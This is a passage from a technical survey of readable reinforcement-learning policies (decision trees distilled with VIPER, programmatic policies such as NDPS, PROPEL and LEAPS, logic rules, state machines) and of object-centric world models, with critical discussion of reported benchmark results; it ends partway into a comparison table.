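Their algorithm, VIPER, is also the one that extracts the trees in SCoBots. It needs a trained network, the teacher, and the teacher's Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the teacher, and $V(s)$ is the same estimate for the teacher's own choice of action. VIPER then repeats four steps:

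1. Let the current policy play and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every recorded state with the action the teacher would take there, and add the results to all the earlier data.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

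After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree it has produced. The first two steps come from an older algorithm, DAgger. They matter because a tree trained only on the teacher's games gets no examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it doesn't learn how to recover from them.

The weight in the third step is VIPER's main addition. In a made-up example from Pong, state A has the ball at the far end of the screen, and the teacher values its best action at 0.90 and its worst at 0.88. In state B the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the values are 0.90 and −0.90. Each state's weight is the difference between its two values, 0.02 for A and 1.80 for B, so VIPER draws state B 90 times as often.

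Suppose the tree can add only one more comparison. One candidate would correct the tree's action in ten states like A, and another would correct it in two states like B. An algorithm that counts mistakes picks the first. With VIPER's weights, the first scores $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ and the second scores $2 \times 1.80 = 3.6$, so VIPER picks the second and the tree learns to return the ball.

In Atari Pong, with a state of positions and velocities, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, scoring 21.0 on average over 50 games. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A tree with 127 nodes was enough for a score of 20, so most of the 769 nodes serve only to raise the score from 20 to 21. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes,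 too many for a person to read in full.

An example in the same paper shows how misleading it can be to count a policy's disagreements with the teacher. The teacher walks left along a corridor and, at one spot, steps down to collect a reward of $T$. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at that spot, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. Always going right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet leads to a different reward that is less than 1 below $T$. Bastani and colleagues use the loss $V(s) - Q(s, \pi(s))$, which penalizes a policy based on the action it actually takes and correctly ranks the policy that goes right above the one that goes left.

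VIPER's sampling weight is a cruder version of that loss because it uses the worst available action instead of the one the tree chooses. In this corridor, stepping down anywhere else ends the episode with no reward. Every state therefore has one disastrous action, so all the weights are equal and the weighting reduces to counting mistakes. The weight helps when states differ in how much the worst action would lose, as they do in Pong.

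It also requires Q-values, which policy-gradient networks don't provide, so for these networks Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the action's probability. The weight then depends on how much probability the network assigns to an action, which can be very high even in a state where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome.

### Searching for a program with a neural teacher

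A tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold is an awkward way to express smooth control, such as how hard to press an accelerator. For the racing simulator TORCS, Verma and colleagues gave the learner a small language suited to the job. Its central part is

$$E ::= C \;\mid\; \textbf{if } B \textbf{ then } E \textbf{ else } E, \qquad C = c_1 P + c_2 I + c_3 D.$$

A program $E$ is either a controller $C$ or a choice between two programs, made by a condition $B$. The condition compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The controller is the standard PID formula, in which $P$ is the current distance from a target value, $I$ is the sum of the last few distances, and $D$ is the latest change in the reading. Verma and colleagues call this partly filled-in program a sketch, and the learner has to find its conditions,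 targets and constants.

The Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) algorithm first trains a network to drive. It then generates a pool of programs that imitate the network, tests them on the track and begins the search from the best one. In each round, it lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their constants to match the network's actions. It keeps the closest match, runs that program for a lap, and queries the network for the actions it would have taken in the situations that came up. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

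On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder track, Aalborg, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50 seconds. Without the network as a guide, the search found a much slower program for the easier track and none for Aalborg within twelve hours. Without the sketch, it found no program for either track.

The sketch already contained much of the driving skill. When Verma and colleagues banned conditions, leaving one PID controller for each control, the program was 0.04 seconds slower on the easy track and about 6 seconds slower on Aalborg. On the easy track, the search mostly added a good set of constants.

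A program that imitates a network as closely as possible is not necessarily the best program in the language. The network may rely on manoeuvres that the language can't express, and a poor copy of them can be worse than a simpler strategy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with PROPEL, which goes back and forth between the two kinds of policy. It starts from a program $\pi$ and adds a small neural correction $f$:

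$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s).$$

Policy gradients improve $f$ while $\pi$ stays fixed. A DAgger-style search then fits a new program to the combined policy $h$, and the cycle starts again. Because $\lambda$ is small, the teacher never gets far from what a program can do. One of the resulting acceleration rules, in simplified notation, is

```
if TrackPos is between -0.011 and 0.011:
    PID on RPM with target 0.45
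else:
    PID on RPM with target 0.39
```

with constants 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39 for $P$, $I$ and $D$ in both branches. Suppose the car is in the middle of the track and the last five engine-speed readings are 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. Using the formulas from the 2018 paper, $P$ is 0.02, $I$ is 0.20 and $D$ is −0.01, so the output is $0.07 + 0.01 - 0.53 \approx -0.46$. The program eases off although the engine is still below its target, because the speed is rising and the constant on $D$ is so large. A reader who looked only at the two targets would have guessed the opposite.

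The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs on three tracks, and the share of runs that ended in a crash. The networks were trained with DDPG.

| Policy | G-Track | Aalborg | Ruudskogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 340.3 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 78.8 (24%) | 101.1 (40%) | crashed (68%) |
| NDPS program | 108.3 (24%) | 163.3 (40%) | crashed (68%) |
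| PROPEL program | 93.7 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 124.6 (16%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 (24%) | 110.6 (40%) | crashed (68%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |

NDPS and VIPER have exactly the same crash rates as the network they copied, so making the policy readable did not remove the network's failures. PROPEL crashed much less often, but its first program was the hand-written controller in the top row, which is very slow and never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, the agents failed on several tracks.

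They also prove a bound on PROPEL's average cost over $T$ rounds. It exceeds the cost of the best program by an amount of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta,$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $\beta$ bound the variance and bias of the gradient estimates and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in fitting a program. Fitting errors therefore don't pile up from one round to the next. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which gives the search a single valley to descend. I know of no reason to expect that of a racing car, so the theorem explains the design better than it predicts the lap times.

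### Searching a learned space of programs

NDPS and PROPEL both need a person to supply the outline of the program. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement with LEAPS. LEAPS writes programs for Karel, a grid in which an agent moves around, picks up markers and puts them down. The programs can use loops, five actions and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the cell in front is clear.

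LEAPS tries to learn a smooth vector space of programs. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs, averaging 18 tokens each, without reference to any task. An encoder network converts each program into a vector, and a decoder converts the vector back into a program. Three training losses shape the vectors. The first trains the decoder to reproduce the program's text, the second compares what the original and decoded programs do when run, and the third trains a separate network to predict the program's actions from the vector.

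The comparison of behaviour is needed because programs with different text, like "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", can do the same thing. The score is the share of steps before the two programs first differ. For example, *move, move, turn left, move* and *move, move, turn right, move* agree for the first two of four steps, so they score 0.5. The matching final step doesn't count, because by then the agents are facing different ways.

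For a new task, LEAPS samples a batch of vectors, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and measures their rewards. It then moves the sampling distribution towards the vectors whose programs earned the highest rewards, and repeats. LEAPS uses the same vector space for every Karel task and does not use a teacher.

Later work has cast doubt on whether learning the space is worthwhile. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis reported in 2024 that simple local search, which edits the text of a program and keeps edits that raise the reward, beat LEAPS on Karel. Small edits to a program require no training and apparently give a search about as good a neighbourhood as small steps in the vector space do.

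### Logic rules with adjustable weights

Trees and Karel programs refer to fixed inputs, whereas a logic rule can refer to *some* object, as in "jump if there is an enemy close to the player". The same rule therefore works for two enemies or ten, without the zero-padding that a policy network needs when the number of objects varies.

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting published in 2023, makes such rules trainable by replacing true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. To choose the rules, it starts with very general ones, adds one condition at a time, and keeps candidates that agree with the behaviour of a trained neural agent. Gradient-based reinforcement learning then adjusts a weight for each remaining rule.

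As a simplified example, suppose "X is an enemy" has truth value 1.0, "X is close to the player" has 0.9, and the rule's weight is $w$. The rule then contributes $0.9w$ to the score for jumping, so the score changes smoothly with $w$ and has a gradient. The rule's structure is still discrete, which is why NUDGE needs a separate search for it. The policy is also somewhat less clear, because if five rules each contribute a little to an action, no single rule explains it.

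### Programs written by language models

Random search wastes most of its time on programs that no programmer would write. A language model trained on a great deal of human code can propose sensible candidates immediately. In *Code as Policies*, a 2022 robotics paper by Liang and colleagues, the model receives an English instruction and a few examples, then writes a short Python program that calls ready-made functions to locate objects and move the robot's arm. If a program like this performs badly, a designer can give the model the errors and the reward and ask for a revision.

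A language model can also be combined with a conventional search. InnateCoder (Moraes et al., 2025) has a language model write programs before any training, then uses them as building blocks in a local search over larger programs.

The finished program is a readable policy as long as it chooses actions without calling the language model. If the agent queries the model at every step, a neural network is making the decisions again. Descriptive variable names can also mislead. A model may name a variable `nearest_enemy` when the code finds the nearest object of any kind, and a reader who trusts the name will miss the mistake.

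### Giving the agent a memory

A decision tree whose only input is the current state responds the same way every time that state occurs. In many tasks, though, the right action depends on the stage of the task. LEAPS programs keep track of the stage through their position in the code, so an agent halfway through a loop that repeats five times will behave differently from one that has just finished it.

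A state-machine policy makes the stages explicit. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes one for getting out of a tight parking space, based on a 2020 system by Inala and colleagues. In the first mode, the car drives forward and to the left. When the gap to the car in front shrinks to 0.30, the policy switches to a second mode, in which the car reverses to the right. The car alternates between the two modes until it has cleared the car in front, then straightens up and stops. A person can read the modes as the steps of a manoeuvre, even though the learned modes have no names.

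Inala and colleagues train the machine with a teacher and a student. The teacher finds loop-free sequences of actions that earn a high reward and stay close to the student's current behavior. The student groups similar stretches of these sequences into modes and searches for conditions that explain the switches between them. These steps repeat until the teacher and student agree well enough. Trivedi and colleagues object that the number of possible transitions can grow with the square of the number of modes. Ten modes allow 90 different switches, each of which may need its own condition.

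Quantized bottleneck networks, introduced by Koul, Greydanus and Fern in 2019, start from the opposite end. They take a recurrent network, which carries a hidden memory vector from step to step, and convert it into a state machine:

1. Train the recurrent network as usual.
2. Train a small encoder and decoder that squeeze the memory vector through a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and another pair that does the same for the observation.
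3. Insert both into the network and train it a little more to repair the damage.
4. Let the agent play, and write down which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code.
5. Merge states that lead to identical behaviour.

Eight three-valued code entries allow $3^8 = 6{,}561$ memory states, but a simple game may use only a handful. An overseer can then count the states and draw the arrows between them. This is an improvement on a hidden vector, but the states and the observations that label the arrows have only numbers, not names. To learn what state 7 means, a person has to look through the frames in which it occurs and guess, much as with the numbered concepts in the Go agents of *Prism*. The table also has no entry for any combination of state and observation that never came up while the agent was playing.

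### What readable policies cost in reward

The most cited evidence that a readable agent can match a pixel agent is the SCoBots comparison from 2024. Delfosse and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames and with three random seeds each. SCoBots scored slightly higher in Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis, and about the same or better in the other four games. They also trained faster, taking 7.5 hours on average compared with 10.8 for the pixel agents.

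The SCoBots received near-perfect object information from the game's memory and, in some games, extra reward. In Skiing, the guided agents were also rewarded for approaching the flags and for speed. They reached human level, while the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did worse than random play. That gap reflects Skiing's badly delayed reward more than the use of decision trees.

The pixel agents also had to learn to interpret images, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much performance is lost by making the *policy* readable. Measuring that requires giving a network the same readable state, as Rajabpour and colleagues did for Karel in 2025. Their plain network received the same kind of sparse perceptions as the programs, plus its own previous action as a minimal memory. The table shows average returns on small grids, where the maximum is 1.00.

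| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Network, whole grid as input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Network, sparse input and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Compared with the network that sees the whole grid, LEAPS looks strong on TopOff and FourCorner. Against the network with sparse input it never wins and loses on three tasks out of five. The sparse state was helping all along, and the program was costing reward. Part of that cost may come from the search, since a better program might exist in the language without LEAPS finding it. (Whether programs hold up better than networks on unfamiliar tasks is a separate dispute, which this table doesn't settle.)

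*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, May 2026) reports results more favourable to programs. It studies job-shop scheduling, where each job needs a series of machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often already use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "shortest processing time first". The paper's system, ProRL, learns a program that chooses among five of these rules at each step. The program's conditions are weighted sums of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free.

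ProRL searches for programs directly, without a neural teacher. It randomly changes a program's structure, tunes the constants of each variant, and keeps the best. The tuning uses Bayesian optimization, which picks promising values based on past trials. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for a network choosing among the same five rules and 7.7% for the best single rule. When ProRL was limited to 100 practice schedules, the gap was 4.2%.

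ProRL and the network choose among the same actions, but they differ in both the form of the policy and how it is learned. Hu and colleagues trained the network with a policy-gradient method. The reward arrives only when the last job finishes, so it is hard to estimate with such a method how much each decision mattered. ProRL only compares finished schedules, so some or all of its lead may come from the search rather than the program.

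ProRL faces tougher competition from networks that build or improve schedules directly. At least one of these networks beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 problem sets in the table that Hu and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, often by one to three percentage points. ProRL also trains afresh on each problem, so its scores measure how well it can search for a program that fits one problem, not whether that program would work on another.

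### How large must a good program be?

All of this evidence is experimental, and when a search fails, it is hard to know whether a good short program exists. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such programs exist for a class of gridworlds. Each world is a square divided into polygonal regions, and each region allows movement only in certain directions. The agent must reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

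Assigning one direction to each region isn't enough, because in one of their examples the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. Their language uses a sequence of loops. Each loop contains instructions of the form "from this line segment, head for that one, as close as possible to this point" and runs until the agent reaches a given edge. A path that spirals inwards around the target needs only four starting segments in one loop, however many times it goes round.

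Whenever the target is reachable, some program in this language provably reaches it in the fewest possible moves, and the proof gives an upper bound on the program's size. The proof works backwards from the target and builds a tree of shortest paths. These paths never cross themselves, which greatly restricts how they can revisit the same edges. A very long path therefore has to consist largely of repeated circuits, which a loop can describe briefly.

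The theorem leaves most of the practical problem open. It assumes a deterministic, two-dimensional world, and the algorithm needs the full map in advance, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover it. In three dimensions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a path to the target even exists. An optimal program for one map may also be useless on another, because it is full of the first map's coordinates.

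Hu and colleagues offer a bound of a different kind, for programs that split the state space with conditions. If every split shrinks the pieces by a factor $c < 1$, and the value of a state changes only gradually, then the best program of depth $d$ falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\, c^d,$$

where $L_V$ and $L_Q$ measure how fast the values can change. Deeper programs are therefore better, at an exponential rate. But their own programs have five input quantities and a maximum depth of 4, which gives at most 16 pieces. Cut a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into 16 pieces, and at least one of them is still more than 0.8 across. At that depth $c^d$ has barely begun to shrink, so the theorem can't be the reason the programs work. A likelier reason is that the five dispatching rules are decent to begin with.

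### Choosing a form for the task

Training an ordinary network on the readable state is a sensible first step, whatever form the final policy will take. The network's score is a rough estimate of how well a policy can do with that state. If the network does badly, the state or the reward needs attention, and more program search won't help. If it does well and the readable policy doesn't, the problem is in the policy's form or in the search. The network can also serve as the teacher for a decision tree or a program.

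A distilled tree is the obvious choice for tasks like Pong, which need quick reactions and have only a few discrete actions, provided the state already contains the relations the tree would otherwise have to approximate. It is useful to look at the whole curve of score against size before choosing a tree, because a designer who can accept 20 points instead of 21 gets a tree a sixth as large.

Smooth control needs a program sketch built around controllers that engineers already trust, with the learner setting the constants. In TORCS, starting from a slow but safe program helped a lot. When the agent has to choose among existing rules, as in scheduling, searching directly for a short program may be enough without any teacher, because candidates are easy to test and most perform tolerably.

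Logic rules suit tasks where the number of objects varies, and state machines or programs with loops suit tasks that have stages. I would use a quantized network only when a recurrent policy already exists and nobody can write down its stages, because someone then has to work out what the numbered states mean. A language model is worth trying early if there is a good library of perception and action functions to call, because a first draft takes little effort and the result is ordinary code that a programmer can test.

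## Learning a world model made of objects

A readable policy lets an overseer work out which action an agent will take, but not what will happen next, which a world model predicts. If the model is made of objects, its prediction has one entry per object, so a person could in principle see that a robot's arm will reach the cube in five steps and push it to the left. But most of these entries are slots, which are unnamed vectors that slot attention extracts from an image, and only some of their contents are easy to read.

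### From slots to a forecast

ObjectZero, the agent from *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, has a fairly simple world model. A frozen encoder turns the current image into $K$ slots. For each pair of slots, a small "edge" network computes a vector that stands for the influence of one on the other. A "node" network then predicts each slot's next value from the slot itself, the action and the sum of these influences:

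$$\hat z^{\,i}_{t+1} = \text{node}\Big(z^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j \neq i} \text{edge}(z^i_t, z^j_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The model applies the same two networks to every slot, so what they learn from one collision applies to all pairs of objects. Training reduces the difference between each predicted slot and the one the encoder extracts from the next real image. Similar networks predict the reward, the value of the situation and the policy by adding up their outputs over all the slots.

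The comparison only makes sense if slot 2 holds the same object in both images, which slot attention doesn't guarantee because it starts from random slots. ObjectZero therefore starts each new frame from the previous frame's slots. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, an agent that instead reorders the slots to find the closest match. If the slots are mismatched, an overseer who follows slot 2 through a forecast may start with the cube and end with the gripper.

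The model also has to learn which objects an action affects. A motor command moves the arm directly and the cube only through the arm. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, first tried to predict all the slots from a single action vector. This worked badly because that one vector had to carry all the information about every object. Their agent, COMET, instead attaches a copy of the action to each slot and lets the network learn which objects respond.

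An agent can plan by trying out actions in the trained world model. In their slot-quality study, Nazirjonov and colleagues used a planner that samples 300 action sequences, each covering 25 environment steps. It runs them through the world model and keeps the 30 whose predicted slots end up closest to the slots of a goal image. Then it samples 300 new sequences around those 30 and repeats the cycle, for a total of 30 rounds and 9,000 simulated sequences per plan. COMET and ObjectZero instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches.

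The other use is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next slots and the reward, and this repeats for several steps without interacting with the real environment. The policy therefore needs much less real experience, but once trained, it acts without using any predictions from the model.

### DreamerV3's codes

The baseline in most of this work is DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It trains its policy in imagination, but its state has no division into objects. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, describe the state as two parts:

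$$h_t = f(z_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is a continuous memory vector, and $z_t$ is a sample that depends on both $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. When the model predicts future steps, it has no image, so it predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Training makes this prediction and the image-based version more similar.

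The codes in the sample $z_t$ have no assigned meanings, although they are discrete like symbols, each chosen from a finite list. A ball's height might depend jointly on five codes that each also help describe the background. Even if we knew what every code meant, we would still not know what is in $h_t$, which carries information from earlier frames.

Dividing the scene into objects doesn't make the codes readable either. STICA describes each slot with 16 codes, each with 8 possible values, so one object can be described in $8^{16}$, or about 281 trillion, ways. The taxi world's seven named yes-or-no terms allow only 128 descriptions.

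### Do objects raise the score?

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy on imagined slots and reported that it outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both of which have an undivided state, on simulated robot tasks that depend on relations between objects. The agents differ in many other ways, so it's hard to tell from this result how much the object slots contributed.

ObjectZero offers a cleaner comparison because it reuses the code and nearly all the settings of EfficientZero V2, a tree-search agent without objects. The comparison covers two tasks, with three random seeds. In the first, a robot finger must touch a target before it touches any other object, and in the second, a robot arm must lift a block. ObjectZero learned about as fast as EfficientZero V2 on both, and slightly outperformed DreamerV3 at lifting. So the object structure didn't lower reward on these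 tasks, but it didn't raise it either, even though ObjectZero's encoder had the benefit of extra images collected in advance.

Nishimoto and Matsubara report larger gains for STICA. They tested it on eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated vehicle with a first-person camera drives to targets or presses buttons among obstacles. Over three runs, STICA averaged 12.38 points, DreamerV3 10.20, TWM (a transformer world model without objects) 8.39 and TD-MPC2 3.73. STICA's lead comes mostly from the button tasks. On the easier button task with the "Point" vehicle, STICA scored 11.52 and DreamerV3 4.01, while on the simplest driving task STICA scored 13.63 and DreamerV3 19.13. On a separate task of pushing a particular object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. Safety Gym also records safety failures, but the paper reports only reward, so the scores don't show whether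 STICA drove more safely.

The same paper tested STICA with its parts removed one at a time on two of the button tasks. A version with the object-centric world model but without STICA's policy and value networks did only slightly better than TWM, so most of the improvement came from the networks that use the slots to choose actions. This fits the ObjectZero result, where the objects alone gave no advantage.

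Vakhitov and colleagues ran COMET on eight tasks, five of them from one benchmark that asks the agent to pick out a target among distractors. When each score was divided by the best result any method achieved on that task, COMET's average across all tasks was ahead of its competitors' early in training, but its results varied widely by task. COMET led clearly on two of the comparison tasks, was about level with the other methods on a shooting game, and did worse than OCDreamer, an object-based variant of Dreamer, on block lifting and cube pushing. Vakhitov and colleagues suspect the weaker results came from the encoder, which sometimes put the cube and the background into a single slot.

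OC-STORM (Zhang et al., 2025) uses a segmentation model to find objects, then feeds their features and features of the whole image to a transformer. The overseer knows what each object is because a person marked examples of it. However, the whole-image features also bring the rest of the picture into the forecast, creating a side channel like the one that appears when an Atari agent receives the frames as well as the object list.

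Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, represent interactions between objects explicitly in a model called FIOC-WM. The upper level of its policy chooses which kinds of interaction should happen and in what order, and the lower level carries them out. A made-up example of a plan is "gripper with cube, then cube with shelf", which would be very convenient for an overseer to read. But the model learns its interactions from pixels, so somebody would still have to work out what each type means. Feng and colleagues report that FIOC-WM learns from less experience and generalizes better than other world models on simulated robot tasks.

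### Weights for relevant objects

STICA and COMET also estimate how much each object matters for the current decision. A small network gives slot $k$ a relevance $p_k$ between 0 and 1. The policy is a transformer, in which a special action token collects information from the slots by paying more attention to some than to others. STICA multiplies the token's attention to slot $k$ by $p_k$ and multiplies the attention between slots $i$ and $j$ by

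$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j),$$

so relevant slots mostly exchange information with other relevant slots. Suppose the action token would have divided its attention equally between the target button, with relevance 0.9, and an obstacle, with relevance 0.1. After the adjustment and rescaling, 90% goes to the button and 10% to the obstacle.

Nishimoto and Matsubara coloured the image according to these weights. The network that estimates the value of a situation attended only to the target, while the policy also gave some weight to other objects. Without the relevance scores, attention was spread over many different things.

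Pictures like this are useful for spotting an agent that is watching the wrong object, but they are weaker evidence about causes than the word "causal" in both papers' titles suggests. Vakhitov and colleagues state that the scores are learned relevance weights, not measured causal effects. COMET's scores also apply to vectors that have already passed through a transformer, where each slot can take in information from every other slot and from earlier steps. An obstacle with a relevance of zero could therefore still affect the action through the button's vector. STICA's policy works on the current slots directly, so there is less mixing before the weights apply.

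### AXIOM, a model that grows during play

A very different way to build a world model is to give up neural networks altogether. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that builds its model out of simple statistical components and adds new ones whenever the old ones can't explain what happens. It has four parts:

1. Each pixel is a list of five numbers, its colour and its coordinates. AXIOM explains the pixels as a set of coloured blobs, and every blob has a position, a colour, a width and a height.
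2. Blobs with similar colours and shapes receive the same type number.
3. A library of simple motions, such as "moving left at constant speed", predicts where a blob goes next. All objects share this library.
4. A last component selects the motion and predicts the reward from the object's type, the action, and the distance and type of the nearest other object.

All four grow by the same rule. AXIOM creates a new component when the best existing one gives an observation less than $\alpha$ times the probability that a blank component would. For example, if the blank component gives a ball's first bounce a probability density of 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.0001. The component for "moving down at constant speed" gives the bounce a far lower density than that, so AXIOM adds the bounce as a new motion after a single occurrence. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge components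 that make similar predictions. It can combine several separate punishments at the bottom of the screen into one rule that losing the ball there is bad.

AXIOM chooses actions by running candidate plans through the model and scoring each on predicted reward plus a bonus for learning something new. It has no separate policy network, so the action is based on the forecast for the highest-scoring plan, which consists of coloured blobs moving along paths. For a bat-and-ball game called Impact, the paper shows one such path over the next 32 steps and maps where on the screen the model predicts rewards and punishments.

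The AXIOM paper introduces ten simple games to compare AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a model-free agent designed to learn from little experience. Each agent had only 10,000 steps per game. The table shows the average total reward over ten seeds.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
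| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM's results for Gold and Hunt are very strong, and it needs at most 1.6 million parameters where DreamerV3 uses 420 million. But the paper's claim that AXIOM is better or on par in every game doesn't match its numbers for Cross and Drive. The bonus for learning seems to be part of the problem, since AXIOM's average was higher without it in eight of the ten games, and rose from −68 to −7 in Cross. Merging matters a great deal in some games, and without it the score in Gold dropped from 190 to 45.

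The games suit this model unusually well because every object is a sprite of a single colour, which a coloured blob describes almost perfectly, and objects rarely affect each other unless they are close. Neither is true of a photograph of a kitchen. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions were built in by hand and that the method cannot yet handle Atari. Ten thousand steps is also very little training for a deep network, and the baselines improve with more.

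### Good pictures, failed grasps

Not every object-centric model has succeeded. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) tested whether separating objects and their properties helps an agent handle new combinations. Their model, DLPWM, uses deep latent particles, which here have a depth, scale and transparency as well as a position and a vector of unnamed visual features. The model learned from recordings of a robot arm handling a cube, a ring or an L-shaped piece in red, blue or green. The training recordings covered seven of the nine combinations, including every shape and every colour, and the researchers kept the other two for the test.

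The table compares how well DLPWM and DreamerV3 reconstructed images. SSIM measures structural similarity, and higher is better. LPIPS uses a pretrained network to measure how different two images look, and lower is better.

| Test | SSIM, DreamerV3 | SSIM, DLPWM | LPIPS, DreamerV3 | LPIPS, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube only | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Seen combinations | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
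| Unseen combinations | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

The SSIM differences are within the margin of error, but DLPWM is clearly better on LPIPS, including on objects it had never seen. The two models predicted 15 steps ahead about equally well, each with an LPIPS of 0.118 on the unseen combinations.

Ferraro and colleagues then trained policies on DLPWM's state to lift the cube, combining the particles with either a graph network or a transformer. With both, the arm learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it. DreamerV3 did better. Since the policies never mastered lifting the ordinary cube, the researchers didn't test their original idea that the policies would cope better with new combinations.

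To find out what had gone wrong, Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 moments of contact in ten episodes. The position, scale and visual features of an object's particle began to shift about ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close to the object. The particle should change only once the arm touches the object. The researchers think these false changes confuse the policy just when it needs precise information.

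That explanation is plausible but unproven. They didn't correct the particles near contact to see whether the policy would then lift the cube, and they proposed smoothing each particle over time but didn't try it. An approaching arm can also hide part of the cube from the camera, which would shift the centre of the visible part even if the model were perfect. The world model also kept learning while the policy trained, so the features the policy used may have changed meaning. The experiment was small, with two seeds for each of the two networks.

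ObjectZero shows that a state made of objects doesn't prevent an agent from lifting things, since it slightly outperformed DreamerV3 at lifting a block in the same simulator. Its encoder was frozen, its slots had no explicit positions, and it planned with tree search, and any of these differences might explain its success.

### Contact and changed shapes

The slot-quality study by Nazirjonov and colleagues, from August 2026, gives further reason to blame DLPWM's particular representation. Their encoder kept the gripper and the cube in separate slots even during a grasp. In the block-pushing task, which depends on contact, their planner succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 2% for random actions. Their cube task provides weaker evidence. The planner succeeded 72.7% of the time, but random actions reached 48% because an episode counts as a success whenever the cube ends up within 4 cm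 of its target.

They also examined hiding slots during training, which is meant to teach a model how objects interact. When the model also received the agent's own position readings, hiding slots did little harm. Without those readings, success in the pushing task fell from 84.7% to 72.0% with one slot hidden, and to 34.0% with two. The model had apparently been using the position readings to fill in the hidden slots, so good results with this method don't show that a model has learned how objects affect each other.

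The robustness tests changed one thing at a time, such as the block's colour or size. When an object's appearance changed, the model with slots lost the least performance. DINO-WM, the slot-free model with pretrained features, lost only a little more, while the performance of LeWM, which learned its single state vector from scratch, collapsed. All three models struggled with a new background colour and failed when an object's shape changed.

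That last result helps explain DLPWM. A model can draw a green ring it has never seen by combining what it has learned about green things and about rings. Predicting what happens when something pushes the ring is harder, because a new shape makes contact at different points and turns differently. Such errors barely affect image scores, since a block at a slightly wrong angle changes few pixels. An overseer who judges a world model by its pictures will therefore tend to overestimate how well it predicts contact between objects.

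### What a person can read from a slot

The table compares what each design makes available to an overseer who has no further tools.

| Model | Readable directly | Not readable without more work |
|---|---|---|
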